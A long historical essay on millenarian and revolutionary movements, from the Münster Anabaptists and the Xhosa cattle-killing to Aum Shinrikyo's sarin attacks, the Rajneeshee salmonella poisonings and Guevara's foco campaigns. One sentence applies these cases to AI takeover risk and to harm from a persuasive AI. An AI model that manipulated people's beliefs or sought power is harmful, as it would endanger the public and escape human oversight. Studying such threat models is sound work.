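### The Anabaptists of Münster

Anabaptists rejected infant baptism and instead baptised adults who professed their faith. Most were pacifists, and both Catholic and Lutheran rulers persecuted them. In Münster, a city in north-western Germany under a prince-bishop, the movement grew out of the sermons of Bernhard Rothmann, a popular reformer whom the guilds protected when the authorities tried to silence him. By late 1533 Rothmann supported adult baptism. GAMEO's encyclopedia entry *Münster Anabaptists* (1957, later updated) credits him with winning over about half of the guild leaders.

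In January 1534 followers of the Dutch prophet Jan Matthijs arrived in Münster and baptised Rothmann and his fellow preachers. More than 1,000 others soon accepted baptism, according to *The Munster Millenarians* (Orton, 2021). The historian Astrid von Schlachta stresses that Anabaptist rule began legally, with a council election that February (*What was the Anabaptist kingdom of Münster, and why is it important*, Anabaptist World). But two weeks before the new mayor took office, armed Anabaptists had seized the city hall and the old council had lost its authority. Within days of the election the new rulers expelled everyone who refused baptism.

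Matthijs predicted that the world would end at Easter and told Anabaptists in the Netherlands to hurry to Münster to escape God's vengeance. Large numbers set out, some of them rich. The authorities stopped most of the travellers on the way and put many to death. Property records show that Anabaptist owners within the city were about as wealthy as the citizens who opposed them, so poverty does not explain the movement's appeal there either.

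By Easter the bishop, Franz von Waldeck, was besieging the city. Matthijs went outside the walls with a few followers to scatter the besiegers, who killed him. His successor, Jan van Leyden, introduced common ownership of goods and polygamy, crushed a revolt, and became "king of the New Zion" after the defenders beat back an assault in August. He sent out 27 apostles to find help, and most were killed for it. Supporters in the Netherlands attacked Amsterdam's town hall in May 1535 but also failed.

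The bishop had military help from both Catholic and Lutheran princes. The Anabaptists could not break the siege, and food ran short. On 25 June 1535 Heinrich Gresbeck, who had lived in the city throughout Anabaptist rule, led the bishop's soldiers in through a gate. The soldiers killed most of the men. The cages that held the corpses of three leaders still hang from a church tower.

Münster's Anabaptists took control of the city less than two months after the first baptisms there and held it for sixteen months. After the city fell, a violent remnant carried on in the Netherlands until about 1544. Most Dutch Anabaptists returned to nonviolence, eventually under Menno Simons, from whom the Mennonites take their name, but rulers across western Europe still used Münster as a reason to persecute them.

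### Sabbatai Zevi

Sabbatai Zevi was a rabbi from Smyrna, in the Ottoman Empire. In 1665 Nathan of Gaza, a young mystic with a reputation as a prophet, declared Zevi the messiah. Letters carried the news to Jewish communities from Yemen to Amsterdam, but nobody counted how many people believed it. An encyclopedia entry, *Shabbetai Tzevi (also Sabbatai Sevi, Zevi, or Zebi, 1626–1676)*, calls the movement the most significant millenarian outpouring in modern Jewish history.

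My Jewish Learning's *Shabbetai Zevi* attributes much of Zevi's appeal to Kabbalah, a mystical tradition that had recently become popular and led people to expect redemption soon. It also offered a reason why a messiah might break religious law, as Zevi did: he had to descend into sin to rescue the holiness trapped there. Once most of a congregation believed, its doubters, including many rabbis, kept quiet for fear of reprisals, so public support probably overstated private belief somewhat.

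Still, many people acted on it. They fasted, repented and filled the synagogues, and Ynetnews' *The Jewish false messiah who died a Muslim* notes that even Jacob Sasportas, one of Zevi's fiercest opponents, approved of these acts. Glückel of Hameln, who lived in Hamburg, recalled in her memoirs that her father-in-law gave up his home and sent her two large casks of food and linen for his voyage to the Holy Land. The casks stood in her house for more than a year.

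The Ottomans arrested Zevi in 1666 and held him at Gallipoli, where believers flocked to visit him, according to COJS's *Overview Shabbatai Zvi and Sabbateanism*. That September they took him to Adrianople and gave him a choice between death and conversion to Islam, and he converted. This convinced most Jews that he was not the messiah, but some argued that the conversion was part of the messiah's mission, and in 1683 about three hundred families in Salonika also converted, according to *A Messianic Epiphany*. Their descendants, the Dönme, kept their belief in him secret.

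Killing Zevi might have made him a martyr. The Ottoman court instead frightened him into discrediting himself, so it did not need a campaign against his followers.

### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return between March 1843 and March 1844. His supporters spread the message through newspapers, tracts and camp meetings. The usual estimate of 50,000 believers, or about one American in 400, is vague. EGW Writings, an Adventist source, traces it to Miller and another Adventist leader, James White.

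Most Millerites were evangelical Protestants who had grown unhappy with their churches. Taylor's *Origins of Millerite Separatism* dates the break to the summer of 1843, when the preacher Charles Fitch told believers to leave those churches. Losing one's congregation was a serious matter in a small town, and some farmers also left their crops in the fields.

When the first deadline passed, a follower found verses that seemed to allow for a delay and worked out a new date, 22 October 1844. Christian History Institute's *American Adventism* reports that excitement revived and that Miller, who had started the movement, accepted the new date only late. When that date passed too, most believers gave up, and many turned against Miller. Christianity Today's *William Miller* (2008) describes one small group in New England, led by James and Ellen White, that held on. It became the Seventh-day Adventist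 Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The Xhosa of southern Africa had lost land to the British Cape Colony in a series of wars, and in 1855 a European cattle disease, lungsickness, began killing their herds. The following year a girl of about fifteen, Nongqawuse, reported meeting strangers who told her that the dead were preparing to return with new cattle, but that people first had to kill their own cattle, destroy their grain and stop planting. Her uncle Mhlakaza took the message to the chiefs. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, came to believe it and told his people to obey.

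The first date passed and nothing happened. Believers blamed those who had kept their cattle, and went on killing their own until the last prophesied date also failed in February 1857. Ashforth writes in *The Xhosa Cattle Killing and the Politics of Memory* (1991) that most Xhosa destroyed their livelihood and that tens of thousands starved. Jeff Peires estimated in *The Dead Will Arise* (1989), the best-known history, that some 400,000 cattle and 40,000 people died. The Cape's governor, Sir George Grey, imprisoned chiefs, sent hungry survivors to work for white farmers and gave much of the emptied land to settlers.

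Historians and Xhosa writers disagree about why it happened. Officials at the time suspected the chiefs of trying to start a war, while many Xhosa have believed that Grey tricked the girl. Peires rejected both explanations. He argued that lungsickness made the prophecy believable, because the cattle were dying anyway, and that Grey exploited a disaster he had not planned.

Peires also identified Mhlakaza as Wilhelm Goliat, a former servant of an Anglican archdeacon, which would help explain how Christian ideas about resurrection entered the prophecy. Davies disputes the identification in *Raising the dead* (2007). Helen Bradford objects that Peires gives Nongqawuse only a secondary role and overlooks what the prophecies criticised in Xhosa society. Peires replied that Bradford was looking at the movement through a feminist lens when he revisited the book at a seminar, described in the University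 of Cape Town's *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life* (2022). Another critique, *Materialism and Idealism in the Historiography of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing Movement 1856–7*, draws attention to wealth, citing Peires's own observation that in one chiefdom the unbelievers relied on men whose families had grown rich independently of the chief. Those men had more to lose and perhaps less reason to do as the chief wished.

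An opinion piece in the Daily Maverick (2025) argues that the Xhosa were culling cattle to stop the disease, and that the story of a mass delusion is colonial propaganda. Disease control could explain why people killed sick animals, but not why they destroyed grain and left their fields unplanted. The disease is therefore better evidence of why people listened to the prophecy than of a purely practical motive.

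### What believers did afterwards

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, shaped many people's ideas about failed prophecies. The three psychologists and several paid observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer just before it. When neither came, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The psychologists reported that believers who had shunned publicity now sought it and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. He argued that winning converts would ease this discomfort by making the belief feel more plausible.

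Festinger's unsealed papers cast serious doubt on this story. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) finds that the group was recruiting long before December. Martin's closest ally, Charles Laughead, sent a letter about the coming flood to editors and publishers. The book reported that apparently none of them had printed it, but a magazine ran it that September. The researchers' own notes record an attempt, before the deadline, to win over five visiting boys by telling them they were among the elect. The group dissolved soon after the deadline, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up.

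The observers also influenced the events they were watching. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry". On the decisive night, Riecken made a sarcastic remark about one of her messages and went outside, then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. According to Kelly, Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after this announcement.

Kelly concludes that the psychologists deliberately misled their readers. Baggio and Amouroux (2026), in *When Criticism Fails*, think the archive cannot show that. They note that Riecken repeatedly denied receiving messages, and that a tired man could have let a sarcastic remark slip at four in the morning. But they accept that Kelly's broader thesis may be right, and they hardly dispute his evidence about recruitment. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects instead that Martin and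 the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs in general. This is true, and it suggests that people can drop a prediction and keep the outlook behind it, but it does not support the claim that failure made this group recruit harder.

Later studies did not find the increase in recruiting that Festinger's theory predicted after a failed prophecy. A Pentecostal group that expected disaster did not start recruiting when none came, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced recruitment.

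The belief that religious groups usually survive such failures also seems to result largely from survivorship bias. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) reports that the most common outcome among published cases is that the group ends, even though surviving groups are easier to find and study. One influential review cited five groups as survivors. Kelly found that two had fallen apart immediately, a third had lost many of its members, and the fate of a fourth was impossible to verify. He also argues that groups whose prophecies rest on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those relying on a leader's private revelations.

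The Millerites illustrate survivorship bias. Most of them left after their prediction that Christ would return in 1844 failed, but the movement seems to have survived because there are still Adventists today.

But belief often survived a first failed prophecy. The Millerites found a new date, the Xhosa killed more cattle, and Münster held out for over a year after Easter 1534. Dutch Anabaptists outside Münster began to doubt its prophets after Easter, when they could still change their minds without losing much. People inside the walls faced a hostile army whatever they now believed, and Xhosa families who had already killed their herds had nothing to go back to. Their persistence may have come as much from a lack of alternatives as from faith.

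### Belief without political control

Only the Anabaptists of Münster clearly made a bid for power. Zevi's case is borderline. Nathan of Gaza predicted that the sultan would hand Zevi his crown without a war, and by some accounts Zevi hoped to persuade the sultan to give Jerusalem to the Jews, but neither man prepared to take anything by other means. Many Xhosa were waiting for the dead to free them from the British, and Nongqawuse sought no office. The Millerites wanted no political power, so they are evidence about persuasion but do not belong in a count of failed bids.

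All four movements were remarkably persuasive. Few political parties could get their supporters to kill their own cattle or walk into a siege. But the bishop's soldiers, the sultan and Governor Grey did not share the belief, and they decided what happened next. The Xhosa sacrifice also destroyed the food and wealth that people would have needed to resist the colony. Persuasion can evidently be catastrophic without giving the persuaders any power, which is a reason not to treat the chance of an AI takeover as a measure of all the harm a persuasive AI could do.

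These movements are weaker evidence that deep belief could never win a state, because three of them expected God or the dead to do the political work. Other millenarians did that work themselves. Secret societies inspired by Buddhist prophecy helped bring down China's Mongol dynasty in the fourteenth century, as CenSAMM notes, and the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–1864 nearly toppled the Qing. The Taiping leader, Hong Xiuquan, believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, but he also had large armies and held Nanjing for eleven years. Aum Shinrikyo in Japan and the Rajneesh movement in Oregon later turned to weapons too, on a far smaller scale.

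## Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneesh movement: from elections to mass-casualty attacks

The Millerites and Sabbatai Zevi's followers did not attack anyone when their hopes failed. Two later sects sought public office, met resistance and poisoned members of the public. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill in 1984 while trying to take over a county in Oregon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, ran for parliament in 1990 and released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

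### Aum Shinrikyo's election campaign

Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist and seller of herbal remedies, started a yoga group in Tokyo in 1984 with fifteen followers. He claimed he could levitate, and later that the god Shiva had given him a mission to save the world. He taught that a catastrophe was coming, and that Aum could prevent it by leading enough people to enlightenment. From 1987 some followers left their families to live as monks and nuns, mostly in the sect's communes, where they fasted and were soon beaten as well.

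Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *オウム真理教* ("Aum Shinrikyo"), puts the sect's membership in March 1995 at 11,400, which was small for a new religion in Japan. But the sect was rich. According to a police history, the Ministry of Justice's *オウム真理教による一連の凶悪事件と最近の動向* ("Aum Shinrikyo's crimes and recent developments"), it ran 20 businesses, including computer shops and restaurants, and forced wealthy followers to join the communes and hand over their property.

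Aum also recruited doctors, lawyers and science graduates, many of them from elite universities. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, a scholarly history of the sect, argues that the harsh training put most people off but produced a small core of extremely loyal disciples. It is less clear why such well-educated people joined. The Japan Economic Foundation noted that Asahara's trial did not explain this, because he stayed silent through most of the hearings.

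In late 1989 Asahara founded the Truth Party to run for the House of Representatives, the lower house of parliament. The police history describes this as a step towards a theocratic state under his rule, while the World Religions and Spirituality Project stresses his wish for publicity. Publicity was the more realistic aim, since he and 24 other members ran for a house with 512 seats. All 25 lost in February 1990 (The Japan Times, *Chronology of Aum developments*, 2004), and Asahara won fewer than 2,000 votes. The press ridiculed the campaign, and Asahara told his followers that a state conspiracy had wrecked it.

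### The attacks of 1994 and 1995

That spring Asahara announced that universal salvation was no longer possible and that only his followers would survive the coming apocalypse. Members with scientific training set up secret laboratories and tried to release a biological weapon in Tokyo to punish the voters. That attempt failed, as did several more in 1993. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that these failures did not deter the group. By then the group was also making sarin, a nerve gas.

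On 27 June 1994 Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a lawsuit against it. Eight people died, and the government later recognised about 140 as injured. The sect had just declared its independence from Japan and set up a government of 22 "ministries" with Asahara as sacred ruler. The police did not yet connect Aum with the attack.

In February 1995, Aum members abducted the brother of a woman who wanted to leave the group, and he died in captivity. The abduction brought the police closer to Aum, and Asahara, expecting a raid, ordered an attack on the subway. On 20 March, five members released sarin on five trains bound for Kasumigaseki, the station beside Tokyo's police headquarters and many of the ministries. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,800. A fourteenth victim died in 2020 after 25 years of illness.

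In 2004 the district court found that Asahara had expected the attack to prevent the raid, but the raid came two days later. According to World-Wide Religious News' *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara*, the court also found that he had planned to spray a far larger quantity of sarin over Tokyo, destroy the capital and bring about a nation ruled by Aum. The sect had built a factory to make the sarin by December 1994, but the police searched its premises before it could carry out the plan.

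Police arrested more than 400 Aum members by the end of 1996. Prosecutors put 189 people on trial, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Trials and Sentencing in Cases Involving Aum Shinrikyo Cult Members* (2004). The state executed Asahara and twelve others in July 2018. Between 80% and 90% of the members left. The courts dissolved Aum as a religious corporation, but in January 1997 an official commission refused to ban it altogether, partly out of concern for religious freedom.

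Parliament instead passed a law in 1999 that lets the security agency inspect the premises of such groups and demand regular reports. Three successor groups still had about 1,600 members in the ministry's recent count. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported that the agency asked on 2 November 2026 to renew the surveillance for a ninth time (*公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求*, 2026).

### The Rajneesh movement in Oregon

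Rajneesh's followers bought a 64,000-acre ranch in Wasco County, Oregon, in 1981 and quickly built a town for several thousand people. State planning laws reserved the land for farming, so the commune had a practical reason to want to control local government. Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, ran the commune and most of its politics.

The Rajneesh movement's bid for power began in Antelope, a tiny town eighteen miles from its ranch. Followers moved in and registered to vote. In April 1982 longtime residents tried to dissolve the town to prevent a takeover, but the newcomers outvoted them, according to The Oregon Encyclopedia. The movement took over the council, renamed the town Rajneesh, raised taxes and sent out armed patrols. This narrowly qualifies as gaining territory, the third stage of success.

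The commune tried to make its settlement a legal city, but Oregon's attorney general argued that a city closed to non-believers was illegal, and the courts agreed at the time. (The state's Supreme Court ruled the other way in 1987, after the commune had collapsed.) Sheela and her associates turned to the county government, which was run by three elected officials. Two of the three seats were up for election in November 1984.

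The commune did not have enough voters. Over several months, some 1,500 followers and sympathisers moved to the ranch. The commune then bused in more than 3,500 homeless people from cities across the country, offered them a home and tried to register them to vote. The Redmond Spokesman's *Offbeat Oregon Part 3* puts the cost at about $1 million. Even so, the commune would have had about 5,500 votes against 14,000, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025).

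Officials halted voter registration in the county on 10 October, and the state sent lawyers to interview every new applicant. Turner and colleagues credit the county clerk with the decision, while Offbeat Oregon credits Oregon's secretary of state. The commune soon lost interest in its guests and left hundreds of them on the streets of Portland and The Dalles, the county's largest city.

Meanwhile, Sheela had also thought of making the other side's voters too ill to vote. In late August members gave contaminated water to visiting county officials, one of whom spent four days in hospital. In September and October they contaminated food at ten restaurants in The Dalles with salmonella. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* describes this as a trial run for election day. Nobody died, though a pregnant woman and her newborn baby barely survived.

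The trial run showed that the plan would fall far short. To win with 5,500 votes, the commune might have had to keep about 8,500 opponents at home on a single day. It had made 751 people ill in a month, and some of them presumably could not vote in the county. Residents had also noticed the commune's other tactics and organised against it. Its leaders withdrew their candidates and dropped the plan for November.

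Health investigators at first blamed poor food handling. When Congressman James Weaver accused the commune in February 1985, critics called him paranoid and prejudiced. The truth came out only after Sheela and several other leaders left suddenly that September and Rajneesh denounced her. Members confessed, and investigators found a laboratory at the commune with a strain indistinguishable from the outbreak strain, as *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) reports. Sheela pleaded guilty in 1986 and served about three years. The ranch was almost empty by the time Rajneesh made a plea bargain over immigration fraud and agreed to leave the country.

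### Whether defeat caused the violence

Japan's Ministry of Justice describes Aum's defeat in the 1990 election as one of the triggers for the sect's arming. The timing and motive of Aum's first attempt to attack the public support this account. The attempt came within weeks of the vote and was meant to punish the people who had rejected the sect.

But Aum had already killed people. In the autumn of 1988 a follower died during ascetic training that Asahara had ordered, and the leaders hid the death. Shuji Taguchi, a member who had helped hide it, decided to leave and go public, and other members murdered him in February 1989. That November they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families who had complaints against the sect, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

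Asahara justified these murders with a doctrine called *poa*. The word had meant a ritual to help a dead person towards a better rebirth. He extended it to killing people before they could damage Aum's mission, because killing them would supposedly save them from ages in hell. One of Sakamoto's killers, a doctor, said he had felt elated to be chosen. By 1989 the sect's books were also predicting an apocalypse, so the election caused neither Aum's willingness to kill nor its pessimism. But the defeat probably did lead Aum to target the general public as well as individuals who might expose it.

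The World Religions and Spirituality Project concludes that the causes of Aum's violence were mainly internal. The beatings and the first death came before any serious outside pressure, and Aum's refusal to compromise greatly worsened its later conflicts with neighbours and the law. An article in Fair Observer agrees that the events of 1988 and 1989 set the group on its course, but adds that outside opposition had been feeding its paranoia.

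Toshihiro Ota, a Japanese scholar of religion, puts more weight on that opposition. In a lecture in 2025 he argued that "deprogramming", in which families had believers confined and pressed to give up their faith, made matters worse. His best example is Masami Tsuchiya, a doctoral student in chemistry whose parents had him locked up for more than a month in 1991. Tsuchiya escaped, joined a commune and became one of the main people who made Aum's sarin. This helps explain why a talented chemist was so angry with Japanese society. It cannot explain the murders of 1989 or the first laboratories, which came earlier. (The lecture appeared in Bitter Winter, a magazine sympathetic to new religions.)

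The police history's explanation also conflicts with the dates. It says Aum took up arms because it saw the election result, local opposition to a new commune and a police search in October 1990 as persecution by the state, but Aum was making weapons well before the search. The history is more convincing on what made the arming possible: a doctrine that approved of murder, absolute obedience to Asahara, isolation from the outside world, and enough money and skilled people.

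Ota also notes that the police were reluctant to investigate Aum when the Sakamotos disappeared. He attributes this partly to the lawyer's membership of a left-wing association that had criticised the police. Nobody solved the case until 1995. An arrest in the winter of 1989 might have stopped Aum whether or not it ever ran for parliament.

In Oregon, the Rajneesh commune poisoned people before the election in order to win it. People in The Dalles began falling ill on 9 September, a month before voter registration stopped. Turner and colleagues present the poisoning as the commune's last resort after officials had blocked the homeless voters, and Offbeat Oregon tells the story in much the same order, but their own dates contradict this. If anything, the commune stopped the poisonings once defeat looked certain, because making voters ill no longer served any purpose.

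Outside pressure may explain more in the Rajneesh case than in Aum's. The commune had lost its legal fight over the city, and in 1983 someone bombed its hotel in Portland. The commune then bought automatic weapons. But the Rajneesh leaders, like Aum's, had already attacked a member of their own group. In the summer of 1984, during a factional struggle, Sheela's closest associate poisoned Rajneesh's personal doctor, who barely survived. Two cases prove little, but in both, violence within the group was an earlier warning than anything that happened in the elections.

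### Failing to gain power and failing to do harm

Both sects would count as failures in a tally of bids for power. Aum never won a seat, and the Rajneesh movement governed only the small town of Antelope and the settlement it built on its own ranch. Yet Aum's two gas attacks killed 22 people, and the two sects together injured or sickened about 6,700.

The expected harm from a bid for power is the chance of success times the harm a success would do, plus the chance of failure times the harm a failure would do. If one bid in a thousand succeeds, the first term may be small, though a government like Hitler's can kill enough people to make it large. The second term depends almost entirely on how many of the other 999 bids hurt people, and how badly.

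Winning power and causing mass harm also require different resources. Aum's 11,400 members were far too few to win an election in Japan, but they included enough chemists to make nerve gas. Many people near the top of the sect seem not to have known how large the weapons programme was, and only a small group of Rajneesh's followers in Oregon knew about the salmonella attack. So a movement that fails to persuade the public can still be dangerous if it persuades a few dozen people with the right skills to do anything it asks.

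Very few sects attempt mass-casualty attacks. This section covers Aum and the Rajneesh movement because they attacked people, so the two cases can't be used to estimate how often sects turn violent. For years after 1995, Japanese journalists searched for the "next Aum" and gave the label to many groups, none of which showed any violent tendencies. Biological attacks are also rare. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that they make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks.

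Governments nevertheless drew broad conclusions from Aum. In the late 1990s some law enforcement officials expected small apocalyptic groups with chemical or biological weapons to be the future of terrorism. Ian Reader, a scholar of the sect, writes that specialists now debate whether this expectation led the United States to underestimate more conventional threats before the 11 September 2001 attacks.

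## Revolutionaries who tried to create the conditions for revolution

In 1921 some of Germany's communists wanted to bring about a revolution without waiting for a war, a slump or some other crisis to weaken the government. Marxists use the word voluntarism for the belief that determined people can do this. Lenin and Hitler each had a crisis to exploit, so their careers are poor evidence for voluntarism. The Russian students who went to the villages in 1874 and the Latin American guerrillas who copied the Cuban Revolution of 1959 are better tests.

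### Going to the people

The Russian radicals known as populists had great faith in the peasants. Young's *Russian thought lecture 6* (2013) explains that they saw the village commune as an alternative to the capitalism spreading through Russia. Some had first tried to organise city workers, but turned to the peasants when this proved harder than they expected, according to *From City Workers to Peasantry* (2017).

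In the spring and summer of 1874, between 2,000 and 4,000 young people left for the countryside. Many had never seen a village. They dressed as peasants, learned manual trades and carried illegal pamphlets, which they read aloud because most of their listeners were illiterate. Followers of the exiled writer Pyotr Lavrov planned to teach the peasants patiently over a long period. Followers of Mikhail Bakunin thought that peasants were natural rebels who only needed somebody to start a revolt. Both groups handed out much the same pamphlets, which promised land to the peasants and factories to the workers.

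Many of the students headed for the Volga and the Don, where huge peasant revolts had broken out in earlier centuries. But Yemelyan Pugachev, who led the revolt of 1773–75, had roused the peasants by claiming to be Tsar Peter III. Yarmolinsky's *Road to Revolution* explains that peasants of that time believed the tsar protected them from their masters. A century later, many still hoped the tsar would give them more land, and some grew angry when students told them to overthrow him. The students started no local revolts and won perhaps a few dozen converts.

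Some peasants handed students over to the police, but apparently this did not happen often. It is still the best-known version of the story, and a column in The Conversation repeats it without qualification. The students took few precautions, so the police caught most of them. The International Institute of Social History's *Illegal popular education in nineteenth century Russia* describes a mixed reception, and quotes a participant, Sergei Kravchinsky, who recalled that peasants left their work when a propagandist arrived. He had written some of the pamphlets, so he may have overestimated their effect. Still, the students' main problem was probably that people listened and then did nothing.

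Some of the students lost their own revolutionary convictions. *The development of the revolutionary movement in the south* (Hay, 1983) describes a meeting in Paris in late 1876 at which a delegate from Kiev spoke of "the fiasco of 1873/4". The delegate said that experienced propagandists had worked well among the peasants, but that new recruits soon abandoned their beliefs once they were far from their student circles.

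The populists had only one large success among the peasants. Near Chigirin, in Ukraine, Yakov Stefanovich recruited more than 1,000 peasants into a secret militia by falsely claiming to act for the tsar. The militia was supposed to redistribute the land, and it lasted about nine months, until the police discovered it in September 1877. Like Pugachev, Stefanovich relied on the authority of someone the peasants already trusted.

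Counts of the arrests in 1874 range from about 700 to more than 1,000. Some prisoners waited three or four years for a trial. In 1877–78 the government tried 193 people together, and the court acquitted many of them. Several participants later said that they would have lost interest if the state had left them alone, and that prison had strengthened their resolve.

In 1876 populists founded a more disciplined secret organisation, Land and Liberty. It split three years later, and one successor, the People's Will, set out to kill the tsar. Its members killed him in March 1881, but no revolution followed.

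The usual explanation for the turn to terror is that the peasants had not responded and the government had persecuted peaceful propagandists. Hay doubts that this fully explains the change, at least in southern Russia. The southerners who chose terror were generally more provincial and less educated than those who had gone to the villages, so they had not all tried to teach the peasants and been disappointed. He suggests that contacts with city workers, liberals and Ukrainian activists also influenced their choice.

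### What the foco theory took from Cuba

Fidel Castro landed in Cuba in December 1956 with 81 companions. The army killed, captured or scattered most of them within days, and about twenty regrouped in the Sierra Maestra mountains. Just over two years later the dictator, Fulgencio Batista, fled the country.

One of the survivors was Ernesto "Che" Guevara, an Argentine doctor. In *Guerrilla Warfare* (1960) he drew three lessons from Cuba: irregular forces can defeat an army, the countryside is the best place to fight in Latin America, and revolutionaries need not wait for all the conditions for revolution to exist, because an insurrection can create them. According to *Cuba's Strategy in Latin America* (2021), Castro told a crowd of almost a million people in February 1962, "It is the duty of every revolutionary to make the revolution."

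The French writer Régis Debray turned these lessons into a general theory in *Revolution in the Revolution?* (1967). In this theory, a small, mobile band, the *foco*, sets up in a remote area and ambushes army patrols. Its victories show the peasants that the army can lose, and the army's reprisals make them angrier. As volunteers join, the band grows into an army. The band also produces a political party, instead of taking orders from one in the city.

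This leaves out much of what happened in Cuba. Castro's movement had an underground organisation in the cities, which sent recruits, weapons and money to the mountains and carried out sabotage. Other groups were fighting Batista too. Students stormed the presidential palace in March 1957, and sailors mutinied at Cienfuegos that September.

Batista was also unusually isolated. He had seized power in a coup in 1952, and by 1958 he had lost the support of much of the middle class. The United States stopped sending him arms that March. That summer he sent about 10,000 soldiers against some 300 guerrillas, but many of his men were reluctant to fight for him, and some units surrendered. By December one of his senior generals was negotiating with Castro.

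The guerrillas probably caused some of this, since the army's defeats in the mountains surely damaged its morale. But Batista had made most of his enemies himself, and the urban underground existed before the guerrillas had won anything. Guevara had seen the war from the mountains, and the mountain commanders went on to run the country. Several leaders of the urban struggle had died, so even the story of a single success was told without some of its participants.

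Guevara wrote in his book that guerrilla war could not succeed against a government that had come to power through some kind of popular vote, even a fraudulent one, until people had exhausted peaceful means. Within a few years he had largely dropped this condition.

### Bolivia, 1966–1967

Guevara spent seven months of 1965 with rebels in eastern Congo and called the expedition a failure. He then chose Bolivia. Its president, General René Barrientos, had taken part in a coup in 1964 but won an election in July 1966, so the choice went against Guevara's own earlier rule.

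According to ARSOF History, which publishes histories of US Army special operations, Guevara planned a band with Cuban veterans at its core and most of its fighters from the Bolivian Communist Party. Once established, it would train further bands for Peru, Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay. Guevara expected Bolivia's government to fall first and the others to follow.

Che Guevara reached La Paz in early November and set up a camp at Ñancahuazú, in the thinly populated south-east. In the diary extracts that Guernica published, he wrote at the end of December that the Cubans were all there and that the Bolivians were doing well, "although only few in number".

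On New Year's Eve Guevara met Mario Monje, the head of the Bolivian Communist Party. Monje offered to resign from the party leadership and bring new recruits, but he wanted to command the band. Guevara answered, "I would be the military chief", according to a National Security Archive text. The party then refused to support the expedition, and Guevara lost the organisation that was supposed to supply most of his men.

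Soria Galvarro, in *Andares del Che en Bolivia* (2023), suspects that the party's leaders were hedging, so that they could claim a part in the struggle if the guerrillas won and say they had always advised against it if the guerrillas lost. But the leaders also had reason to resent the plan. The Nation reports that the CIA intercepted messages in which Castro described the insurrection as "a Cuban show", and that he advised Bolivian communists not to present it as a nationalist movement.

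The band never had much more than 50 members, although Time's *Latin America Elusive Guerrilla*, relying on the Bolivian government, put the number at 60. Fighting began in March 1967, earlier than Guevara had intended, after the army learned of the camp. The guerrillas won their first ambushes and expected news of these victories to bring them peasants and volunteers.

Apparently not one local peasant joined. Many Bolivian peasants had received land after a revolution in 1952, and Barrientos, who spoke Quechua, was popular with them. The guerrillas had studied Quechua too, but people in the area mostly spoke Guaraní. In June Guevara wrote in his diary that he was in a vicious circle, because he needed to operate in a populated area to win recruits but needed more men to operate there. According to the foco theory, early victories would break this circle.

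In April the band had split into two groups, which never found each other again. On 31 August a peasant led one of them into an army ambush at a river crossing, and the soldiers killed nearly all of its members.

Meanwhile, an American team under Major Ralph Shelton was training a new battalion of Bolivian Rangers. ARSOF History describes a nineteen-week course for untrained conscripts, who began arriving in early May with one uniform each and an assortment of weapons. The Rangers went into action in late September and captured Guevara on 8 October. The Bolivian army executed him the next day.

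American help probably hastened the defeat but does not explain it. Ordinary Bolivian troops had destroyed one half of the band before the Rangers finished their training, and the other half had fewer than twenty men left and no recruits to replace those it had lost. The historian Lamberg concluded that the Bolivian campaign had decisively refuted Guevara's strategy.

### Eleven cases and two victories

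A single defeat could be due to bad luck or a poorly chosen location, but there were many other attempts. Wickham-Crowley finds in *Two "Waves" of Guerrilla-Movement Organizing in Latin America* (2013) that Castro's victory set off imitations across Latin America within a year. The imitators staked their lives on a rule inferred from one success, that a small armed band can create the conditions for a revolution, and each new band tested it. According to Weyland's *Diffusion Effects of the Cuban Revolution* (2019), governments defeated all of these insurgencies. A few groups survived, mainly in Colombia, but none of the imitators took power in the 1960s.

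Wickham-Crowley had earlier compared guerrilla movements between 1956 and 1990 in *Guerrillas and revolution in Latin America*. Chamberlain's *Wickham-Crowley, Timothy P. 1992* (2007), a summary with long quotations, lists eleven cases the book examines in detail, six from the first wave and five from the second. Guerrillas won in two of the eleven.

| Result | Government | Peasant support | Cases |
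|---|---|---|---|
| Victory | Personal dictatorship | Strong | Cuba (1959), Nicaragua (1979) |
| No victory | Elected government or collective military rule | Substantial | First wave: Colombia, Guatemala, Venezuela. Second wave: Colombia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Peru |
| No victory | Usually a stronger government with US backing | Absent | First wave: Bolivia, Peru |

The success rate of two in eleven is too high to apply to a new band, because the eleven were mostly the larger movements. The book also mentions various lesser focos, all of which failed. Cuba's success doesn't test the model, because the model came from Cuba. None of the other five first-wave cases succeeded.

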